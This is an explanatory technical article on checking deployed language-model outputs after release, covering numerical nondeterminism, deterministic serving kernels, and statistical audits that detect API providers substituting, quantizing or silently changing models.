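# Measuring and verifying the integrity and quality of AI outputs after deployment

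## What integrity and quality mean, and why identical requests give different outputs

Post-deployment verification of AI outputs means checking what a model produces while people are using it, rather than testing it before release. It covers both integrity and quality. An output has integrity if it came from the model, settings and surrounding software that are supposed to be in use, and quality if it is fit for its purpose. A hospital that drafts discharge letters with a language model (a system that reads and writes text) needs to know that its supplier still runs the model the hospital tested and that the letters are accurate. Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the other.

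The field has no settled vocabulary yet. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI after release and reviewed 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sorted the results into six categories of monitoring: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether service stays consistent), human factors (whether outputs are good and the system is transparent to people), security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts on society. They described best practices, validated methods and common terminology as "nascent", and found no trusted guidelines for choosing methods or tools. Quality falls under both functionality and human factors. Integrity has no category of its own, although an undisclosed change to a model would be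 relevant to most of the six.

### From request to text

Software first cuts a request into tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. The model itself is a long calculation over stored numbers, its weights. From the tokens so far, the calculation produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number, the logit, is higher for a likelier continuation. A standard formula turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

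pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose only three tokens are possible and their logits are 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At T = 0.5 they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, it appends the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The top-k and top-p settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw.

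The randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Most modern serving software uses a sampling method that *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The software adds to each token's logit ℓᵢ a random number gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T, then picks the token with the largest sum, ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. Fixing the seed fixes every gᵢ, so with perfect arithmetic the same request and seed would always give the same text, as would greedy decoding without a seed.

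Several parties and pieces of software stand between the model and the person who reads the text. A provider runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it through a programming interface (API). An operator uses the model to run a product or process and is responsible for its outputs. A harness is the software around the model that supplies standing instructions, memory, tools and default settings. A gateway, if there is one, forwards requests to one provider or another.

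Each of these can alter an output while the weights stay the same. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a gateway, says that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and that values for them "will be ignored". An operator who still sends a temperature of zero therefore gets an answer, but not one produced by greedy decoding. LiteLLM, a maker of gateway software, documents an error for Claude Fable 5.1 whenever a request contains a non-default temperature or top-p, so the operator learns that the setting was not applied.

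### Integrity and quality defined

An output y has integrity if the computation that produced it followed a stated specification, without error or tampering. Karvonen and colleagues call this specification φ and include in it the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. An operator also has to include the harness, since changing the system prompt can alter the output as much as changing the model. Because integrity depends on how y was produced, y may contain clues but reading it can't settle whether it has integrity. Integrity is also relative to φ. If a contract for "Llama 3.1 8B" leaves out the precision, several different computations satisfy it.

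Quality is how well an output meets the requirements of the use it is put to. To measure it an operator needs a scoring rule and a population of requests. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, define the accuracy of a model M as its expected score,

γ = E[L(M(X))],

where X is a request drawn from the population and L gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Both the population and L belong to the use. The same model can have high quality for summarising emails and low quality for tax advice, with nothing about the model having changed.

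Safety, security and provenance overlap with integrity and quality but differ from them. Safety concerns harm, and a chatbot that gives accurate instructions for making a poison may still have perfect integrity and a high accuracy score. Security deals with attackers. An attacker who replaces the weights destroys integrity, but a software bug can also do this. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page that the model reads can leave integrity intact, because the stated model processed the request as specified. Provenance is the traceable origin of content as it circulates, for instance through a watermark that marks text as machine-written. Even a reliable watermark from the right company would not establish which weights, precision or settings produced the text.

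### Four hard cases

A faithfully served model can still give wrong answers. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with publicly available weights, on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark. The model ran in the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and produced identical text at every level of server load tested. It solved 93.63% of the problems. The other 84 answers have integrity because they are genuine outputs of the stated model, but they fail on quality because they are wrong, and running the requests again reproduces the same mistakes.

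If the provider secretly swaps in a different model that answers better, quality rises but integrity is lost, by the definitions. This carries risks even for an operator who might reasonably not mind, because the tests it ran before launch were of a different model and the provider can reverse the swap just as secretly. The improvement is also measured by L, which covers only what the operator thought to score. The new model may score higher on correctness and still break a format that a downstream program depends on.

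Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run, is harder to classify. Kübler and colleagues cite one comprehensive study that found an 8-bit floating-point format "effectively lossless", and another, by Dutta and colleagues, in which compressed models stayed within 2% of the original's accuracy but behaved differently. The two findings are compatible. If a quantized copy gets 50 of 1,000 questions newly wrong and another 50 newly right, its accuracy is unchanged even though 100 answers have switched between right and wrong. Kübler and colleagues object that such flips also occur for numerical reasons in unaltered models, so flips alone do not show that a model was altered. Whether a quantized copy has integrity depends on the specification φ. If the provider promised 16-bit weights, the copy lacks integrity however accurate it is. If the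 provider promised only a model name, the specification is too vague to settle the question and needs to be more precise.

Finally, a correct answer may come from a cache, and its integrity then depends on what the cache holds and how it matches requests. Providers routinely store intermediate results for the opening of a request, so that they need to compute a long system prompt shared by many users only once. This is part of normal serving, provided the stored results belong to exactly the same tokens. The serving program in *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) looks up cached pages by a short code and then compares the actual tokens, so it cannot mix up two different texts with the same code. A cache can also hold finished answers. If the specification allows stored replies to identical requests, and the stated model generated the reply, integrity holds. If the cache matches requests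 that are merely similar, the model never processed the actual request, and the answer lacks integrity even if it is correct. Stored replies also mislead anyone who measures the system by repeating a request, because a hundred copies of one stored answer are only one draw from the model.

### Why the same request gives different texts

Computers store numbers with a limited number of significant digits, and the resulting rounding means that the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay published by the AI company in September 2025, gives a more extreme example, in which ordinary computer arithmetic evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0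 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Language models are exposed to this effect because their calculations consist largely of long sums. These sums commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 7 bits for the fractional part of each number, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32.

The order of addition depends mostly on how many other people are using the service. A provider groups incoming requests into batches and processes each batch together on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip with many cores. Small programs called kernels divide the sums among the cores. When the batch is large, one core can compute a whole sum for one request. When it is small, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces and adds the partial results at the end, which changes the rounding. Each user's result therefore depends on the load at that moment, even though no data passes from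 one user's request to another's. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) gives the same explanation. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the route can also depend on which other tokens are in the batch, as Karvonen and colleagues note.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects as incomplete the explanation that outputs vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. It quotes a version of this explanation in words that appear in Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* The lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, but multiplying one row alone gave different numbers from multiplying it in a batch of 2,048 rows. The lab also claims that a model's calculation repeats exactly if the whole batch repeats exactly, but there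 is at least one exception. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on an NVIDIA GH200, a rerun within the same process matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions. The cause was one attention routine in an NVIDIA library, and every position matched once it was disabled. Varying load therefore explains most of the nondeterminism that operators encounter, though an operator with unusual hardware should test this before relying on it.

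Tiny differences in logits usually don't change the output, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word each time. Each run then continues from different text, so the outputs can keep diverging.

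Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so the variation did not affect quality, at least at that point.

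Hardware and batch size can affect a model's measured accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. For one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across configurations, which is the "up to 9%" in their abstract. The competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the best and worst configurations must have differed by at least six problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Switching to FP32 reduced the standard deviation to zero on AIME and 0.12 points on MATH500. It also cut the share of MATH500 answers that diverged at any point from over 90% to 2.2%, but FP32 roughly doubles memory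 use and running time.

A larger test by Xin and colleagues gives less cause for concern. When they changed only the server load, the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's output changed on 790 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and its final answer changed on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. An operator should expect rounding to alter the wording of many outputs and the final answer in a few. Average accuracy hardly changes over many short tasks, but on a small set of long reasoning tasks, a change in batch size alone can produce what looks like a serious decline.

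### Removing the variation

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in an order that does not depend on the rest of the batch. In attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, a kernel may need to split a sum over 1,000 stored entries into pieces. With ordinary kernels, the number of pieces depends on the load, and the split might be four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the piece size at 256, so the same sum always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. In a separate speed test on the smaller Qwen-3-8B, a job took 26 seconds with default settings and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version.

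This loss of speed has been the main obstacle. *LLM-42* (January 2026) describes a single request for deterministic treatment forcing its whole batch through slower kernels and cutting throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (August 2026) reports losses of up to 74%. Developers who write kernels for their own model can lose much less speed. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout, with "minimal performance overhead". In November Xin and colleagues showed that general serving software can also come close to standard speed. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually, but the software chooses among them according to batch size. Their system fixes the choice in advance and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and its competitor vLLM.

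A setting labeled "deterministic" still needs checking. Qin and colleagues compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the software divided the prompt, and the use of cached results. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced identical logits in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, it did so in only 193 or 242 of 296 batch comparisons, depending on the attention kernel, and in none of the 90 that varied how the prompt was divided. Their own program, which they verified with formal proofs, passed all 5,488 of its comparisons across seven models. They add that a deterministic system can still be incorrect, because it can repeat itself exactly while computing something other than the intended model. Xin and colleagues guarantee matching outputs only within one deployment, so a different arrangement of GPUs may give different text.

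### What "the expected output" can mean

These facts leave three defensible meanings of "the output the operator should have received". In a simplified form of the notation of Xin and colleagues, an output is

y = F(x, s; φ; B),

where x is the request, s the seed, φ the specification and B everything else the server was doing at the time.

If φ fixes the hardware and software, and F does not depend on B, there is exactly one correct text for each x and s, so even a single differing character proves a departure from φ. The text can still match after a departure, because small changes in the logits often leave every token the same. Xin and colleagues therefore compare the bits of the probabilities.

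If B or the hardware may vary, the right standard is agreement within numerical tolerance. Word-by-word comparison of two finished texts is useless here, since they part ways at the first near-tie. The checker instead runs the received text through a trusted reference copy and looks at each position in turn. For greedy decoding the quantity of interest is the gap

d = maxᵢ ℓᵢ − ℓₜ

between the reference's highest logit and the logit of the token t that actually arrived. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, a reference that gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% would show a gap of ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.12, if "have" arrived. A token to which the reference gave 1%, against 90% for its favourite, would show a gap of 4.5. Rounding plausibly explains the smaller gap but hardly the larger one. Karvonen and colleagues set the boundary by experiment, from runs on trusted hardware known to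 follow φ. The more kinds of hardware count as acceptable, the wider the tolerance, and the more room a real deviation has to hide in.

If the temperature is above zero and the seed is unknown, φ determines only a probability distribution over texts, so a single reply can fail only if it contains a token that the settings rule out. If a word has a probability of 10%, the operator learns nothing from seeing it once. In 100 independent replies it should appear about 10 times, with a standard deviation of 3, so 40 appearances would be overwhelming evidence of a change. This evidence applies to the service as a whole, not to the particular reply a customer complained about.

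### What each level of access allows

| Access | Identical text | Within tolerance | Same distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Only if the provider offers repeatable serving | No | Yes, with many requests |
| Token probabilities | As for text only | Yes, against values recorded earlier | Yes, with fewer requests |
| Model weights | Only on matching hardware and software | Yes, for greedy text | Yes, against the operator's own copy |
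| Provider's cooperation | Yes, within a fixed deployment | Yes, including sampled text | Yes |

With text alone, an operator can see that two replies differ but not how close the competing tokens were. The operator then has to compare many replies from the API statistically with many from a trusted source, which may just be the same API a month earlier. Greedy requests would make this comparison easier, but fewer providers now accept them. Documentation from Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, listed temperature, top-p and token probabilities as unsupported for the reasoning models of 2025. Some newer models are exceptions. In the thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature if the request leaves reasoning at its default, and that GPT-5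 does not.

When a provider returns token probabilities, each reply gives the operator far more information, because a shift in the probabilities is visible before any word changes. The operator can record the probabilities for a fixed set of prompts and compare them with later results. This shows whether the outputs have changed since the recording, but not whether the model was the right one when the recording was made. The operator also has to rely on numbers supplied by the provider being checked.

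Checks of open-weight models are much stronger than checks of closed ones because the weights give the checker an independent reference. A model must write its output one token at a time, but a checker who already has the text can process all the positions at once. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the throughput of checking is often three to five times that of generation. If the text was sampled, the checker needs the random numbers used in sampling as well as the weights.

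The sampling seed has to come from the provider, unless the API lets the operator choose it. An operator who has both the seed and the weights can replay the sampling as well as the calculation. A provider that keeps its weights secret could instead give an outside auditor access to them. Providers can also send compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, or disclose their exact hardware and software so that a checker can require bit-identical outputs. Karvonen and colleagues expect this last arrangement to remain uncommon, because real services mix GPU types and custom kernels, and customers want to compare providers whose systems were never meant to match.

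## Testing from outside which model an API is serving

An operator who sends a model name and a request to an API gets back text, but no proof of which model wrote it. The provider might be running a smaller model of the same family, an older release, a quantized copy or another company's model, for some or all requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain that a cheaper model raises the provider's margin, and that a provider under heavy load may send requests to whichever variant has room. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out that hidden watermarks and faulty sampling code also alter the text, even if the weights are right.

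Simple checks are poor at identifying the model behind an API. When Cai and colleagues asked models who they were, the models named only a family and a developer. They answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time, and a line in the system prompt could usually make them give another model's name. Greedy outputs from several APIs never exactly matched those of local copies in 100 requests, but such mismatches are expected because ordinary serving is nondeterministic. A trained text classifier scored about 50%, no better than guessing, at telling a model from a quantized copy of itself, although classifiers of this type tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Tests that compare distributions of replies are more useful.

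### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao and colleagues use a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections could have come from one distribution. The auditor sends the same prompts, at the same settings, to the API and to a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the auditor's own machine. A similarity score k, the Hamming string kernel, counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then sets similarity within each collection against similarity between them:

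MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are replies from the reference, q and q′ are replies from the API, and E is the average over pairs. Suppose two reference replies agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, and so do two API replies. If a reference reply and an API reply also agree at 12, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 9, the MMD is 6. To see whether chance could produce an MMD of 6, the auditor shuffles the labels "reference" and "API" among the replies and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same. This test has a false alarm rate of 5%.

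The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and ten replies per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, the MMD test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five Llama and Mistral models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected a Llama-3 8B fine-tuned for 42 steps more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected every swap to an entirely different model, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

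In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (each one model served by one company), covering four Llama models and nine companies. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven failed. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters outputs. Together AI passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

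A rejection shows that the distributions differ, but not why they differ or whether users are worse off. On a coding benchmark, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

Asking each question ten times is expensive, and a provider could notice it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that sends each prompt to the API only once. The auditor also generates many replies to the same prompt, say 100, from a local copy of the model. To calculate a reply's log-rank score, the auditor finds each token's rank in the local model's list of most likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of those ranks. The auditor then finds r, the share of local replies that score lower than the API's reply, breaking ties at random. If the API is running the same model, r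 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute tends to choose tokens that the claimed model ranks low, which pushes r towards 1.

Over n prompts, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the sorted values r₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ r₍ₙ₎ depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Four evenly spaced values, 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, give the minimum of 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5% cutoff of roughly 0.45. Zhu and colleagues report higher power than the MMD test for the same number of API calls in every scenario they tried: quantization, a hidden system prompt, fine-tuning and full replacement. The test requires a large amount of local generation, and it can't be used on closed models because it needs the weights.

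### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models asked to choose at random favour certain answers, and which ones they favour varies by model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models on OpenRouter for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. The full set has ten such tasks, including numbers, letters, colours, animals and a coin flip, each in four languages. A model's fingerprint is its distribution of answers to each of the 40 resulting question types. The reference fingerprint can come from the developer's own API, so the method also works for closed models.

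To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the question types:

JSD(p, q) = ½·Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½·Σ q·log₂(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 and another splits evenly between 42 and 47, the divergence is 0.31. Two halves of the same model's answers had a median distance of 0.14, compared with 0.46 for different models. With the cutoff set so that both error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of honest claims, or about 12 of the 165 models, and accepted 7.3% of false ones. An audit with 16 question types has an error rate of 9.5%, takes 240 one-word requests, and costs a few cents at most.

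Bruckner also compared the same model across providers. In 10 of 34 pairs, the distance exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. Since 95% of pairs of different models are further apart than that cutoff, Bruckner overstates the result by describing these 10 pairs as further apart than two distinct models typically are. Bruckner acknowledges that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could explain such gaps. A more serious limit for current use is that the method needs a direct answer without hidden reasoning, so the study had to leave out models whose reasoning users can't switch off, including some of the most capable ones.

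### Tracking token probabilities

When an API returns token probabilities, the operator can detect much smaller changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly request a single token of output and test whether the average log probability of each candidate token has changed. They report that this detects a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

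A made-up example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a token has a probability of 50%, and nondeterminism makes its log probability vary between identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.02. The averages of 100 requests before a change and 100 after it then differ by chance by about 0.003, so a shift of 0.01 stands out. That shift corresponds to a move from 50% to 50.5%. An operator who can only count how often the token appears needs about

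n = 7.84·p(1 − p)/d²

replies to detect a change of d in a frequency p, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. For p = 0.5 and d = 0.005, n is about 78,000.

Many APIs don't return these numbers. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven providers in March 2025 and found four that returned none, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adapts the single-token approach to APIs that return only text. Both methods compare an API's responses only with its own earlier responses.

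### When the provider swaps only some requests

All of this becomes much harder if the provider sends most requests to the right model. Let ρ be the share that goes to a substitute. The operator then sees a mixture,

P_mixed = (1 − ρ)·P_claimed + ρ·P_substitute,

and every difference between the two models shrinks by the factor ρ. Suppose the claimed model uses a certain word in 50% of replies and the substitute uses it in 70%. If the provider swaps every request, d is 0.2 and the formula above gives 49 replies. If it swaps 10%, the word appears in 52% of replies, d is 0.02, and the operator needs 4,900. The difference is ten times smaller and the number of replies a hundred times larger. The MMD is a squared distance, so it falls to a hundredth of its former value, and by the same scaling an audit with 250 replies from the API would need 25,000.

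Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an 8-bit copy of a 70B Llama model into those of the original. When 20% of the replies came from the copy, the power of the MMD test was about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. On smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from an 8-bit copy, far below what Gao and colleagues had found for 8-bit quantization. Published power figures evidently don't carry over reliably across setups, so an operator should try a test on a known swap before trusting it.

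Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, take a different approach. A 10% swap barely moves the average, but each swapped reply is still as unusual for the claimed model as it would be in a full swap. They therefore look for individual replies that the claimed model would hardly have written. The auditor runs each reply through a local copy of the model and computes

z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²),

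where sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the surprisal the model would produce there on average, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal. If the surprisals of a reply exceed their expected values by 40 in total and the variances add up to 100, z is 4. For replies that really come from the model, z should be near 0 and should exceed 3 only about once in 740 replies, if it follows a normal distribution. The audit counts how many of 200 replies exceed 3.

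### Many acceptable configurations

Honest providers complicate this count because they serve the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures and top-p cutoffs, add default system prompts, or apply repetition penalties, usually without documenting it. These choices change the distribution of replies, so a test against a single reference configuration will wrongly flag honest providers. The hypothesis under test has to be that *some* acceptable configuration of the claimed model produced the replies, which statisticians call a composite null hypothesis. The audit by Gao and colleagues used a small one, with two acceptable precisions.

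*API-TAIL* handles the variation in two steps. The auditor first finds the temperature that brings the sum of the whole batch's z scores closest to zero, which corrects for shifts that affect every reply. The auditor then sets a threshold for the number of unusual replies. To do this, the auditor generates replies locally under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, simulates honest audits for each, and notes the count that only 5% of those audits exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts, which was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200 in the four settings tested. A 10% swap puts about 20 substituted replies into the batch, and with a threshold of 7, at least eight replies in the batch must look unusual for the audit to flag it.

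Mei and colleagues tested the audit on 26 real endpoints that they judged honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Without the configurations that penalise repetition, the audit flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time. The table gives the audit's power to detect substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests, for replies of up to 30 tokens and of up to 400.

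| Substitute | Short, 10% swapped | Short, 25% | Long, 10% | Long, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 73% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 78% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The audit is good at detecting a model from a different family but unreliable at detecting the previous release in the same family. It was almost useless on long replies from the developer's own deployment of Qwen3.6-27B, and doubling the number of requests did not help. In the paper's comparison on short replies, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests, with thresholds set from the same configurations, had no power to detect a 10% swap. This shows how a wide tolerance can weaken a test, though the inventors of those tests might have adapted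 them better.

The list of acceptable configurations also determines what counts as substitution. This list includes some configurations with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and endpoints running 4-bit weights passed the audit on short replies. An operator who has paid for 16-bit weights would need a different list. Like the rank test, the method requires the claimed model's weights, but an audit costs under $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes an audit that also estimates the share of requests for which the provider has swapped the model, which would be useful in a billing dispute.

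### What audits of real services have found

The worst results come from resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini where the official services are unavailable or too expensive. These services don't document where they send requests. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They mainly used LLMmap, a program that sends a set of crafted questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers.

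Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one on sale, and three more matched the right model but at a suspicious distance. False alarms can't account for these results, because LLMmap wrongly flagged only 3% of honest cases on test endpoints that the researchers had built themselves. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. In the same tests, LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions, compared with 18.67% for the MMD test.

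LLMmap's identification of the model behind an endpoint deserves less trust. In seven of the eleven failures, the best match was another model from the same developer, and in two of those seven it was a newer one (Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of 2.0). Two services' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A model that small should have done far worse. The replies probably differed from the official service's, but the identification is doubtful.

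An endpoint that matched the right model could still be much less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched on all three services, but its accuracy there on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If the specification includes reasoning settings, this would be an integrity failure, but tests of model identity are not designed to detect it. An endpoint's price also did not predict how much accuracy it lost.

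Moonshot AI's comparison of vendors for its open-weight Kimi K2 models shows how much of this can happen by accident. The company says in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that K2's performance is "inconsistent across API vendors". Its check concentrates on tool calls, the structured requests by which a model runs a search or another program. As EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation explains, the check replays a fixed set of conversations to a vendor and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API. One measure is whether each call has the required format. Another, F1, is whether the vendor's model calls a tool in the same cases:

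F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the conversations in which both the vendor's model and Moonshot's call a tool, FP those in which only the vendor's does, and FN those in which only Moonshot's does. In the November 15, 2025 results of Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the official API called a tool 1,958 times and the vendor Fireworks 1,703 times, and every call from both had a valid format. The two would have scored the same on a check of format alone, but with those totals F1 can't exceed 93%. Some disagreement is normal because the test runs at a temperature of 1.

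Most of the known causes are mistakes. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings explained a significant portion of the anomalies users reported, and Moonshot's API now enforces the right ones. An outside user describes a similar case in *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the vLLM blog. When the user ran the same check on K2 with the serving program vLLM, the first results differed sharply from the official API's. The fix included an updated chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into the text the model reads.

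Moonshot has a commercial interest in these comparisons, since it sells the official API and recommends it based on the results. But its checks measure things that customers notice. The current version of the checks has six parts, including image reading, long mathematical answers and programming tasks, and takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

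So far the question has been whether a provider that claims to serve model A actually does. A provider can also change what "A" refers to. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a week earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that this is a separate problem from substitution. The provider doesn't consider the change a swap, and it may be routine maintenance or even a safety improvement. But the name no longer reliably identifies the configuration that earlier claims were about. They call a name stable if it leads to the same configuration for all the users and times a claim is meant to cover.

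Dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, are supposed to provide this stability. Ristea and Mavroudis tested six OpenAI model names using `system_fingerprint`, a label on each reply that OpenAI's documentation says identifies the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 labels, always using the same prompt, seed and account, and a temperature of zero. Replies from the most stable name, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, carried 37 different labels, and those from gpt-4.1 carried 223. No label appeared on more than 18.8% of the replies for any name.

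They rightly conclude that the label can't serve as a stable reference, but the data don't show that the models' behaviour changed 223 times. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the label depends on, and different values may stand for different groups of machines running the same weights. OpenAI now marks the label as deprecated and omits it from its newer Responses API.

A method as sensitive as log probability tracking may detect routine changes that no customer would mind. For closed models, the reference is usually the official API, which may also change. If an auditor collects reference replies in March and tests a reseller in May, an honest reseller can fail because the official model has changed since March. The auditor should collect both sets of replies at the same time.

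### The case against output-only tests

Cai and colleagues conclude that "no universally applicable and robust software-based method exists" for catching a determined provider. Quantizing a model changes its replies too little to detect reliably, and a provider can dilute any difference by sending only some requests to a substitute model. The most basic problem they identify is that a provider able to recognise test requests can send those to the real model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Better statistics can't expose this, because the auditor receives only genuine replies. Token probabilities carry a stronger signal, but the provider can withhold them or return correct ones only to auditors. Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware more promising. It can attest to the software and weights it is running, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

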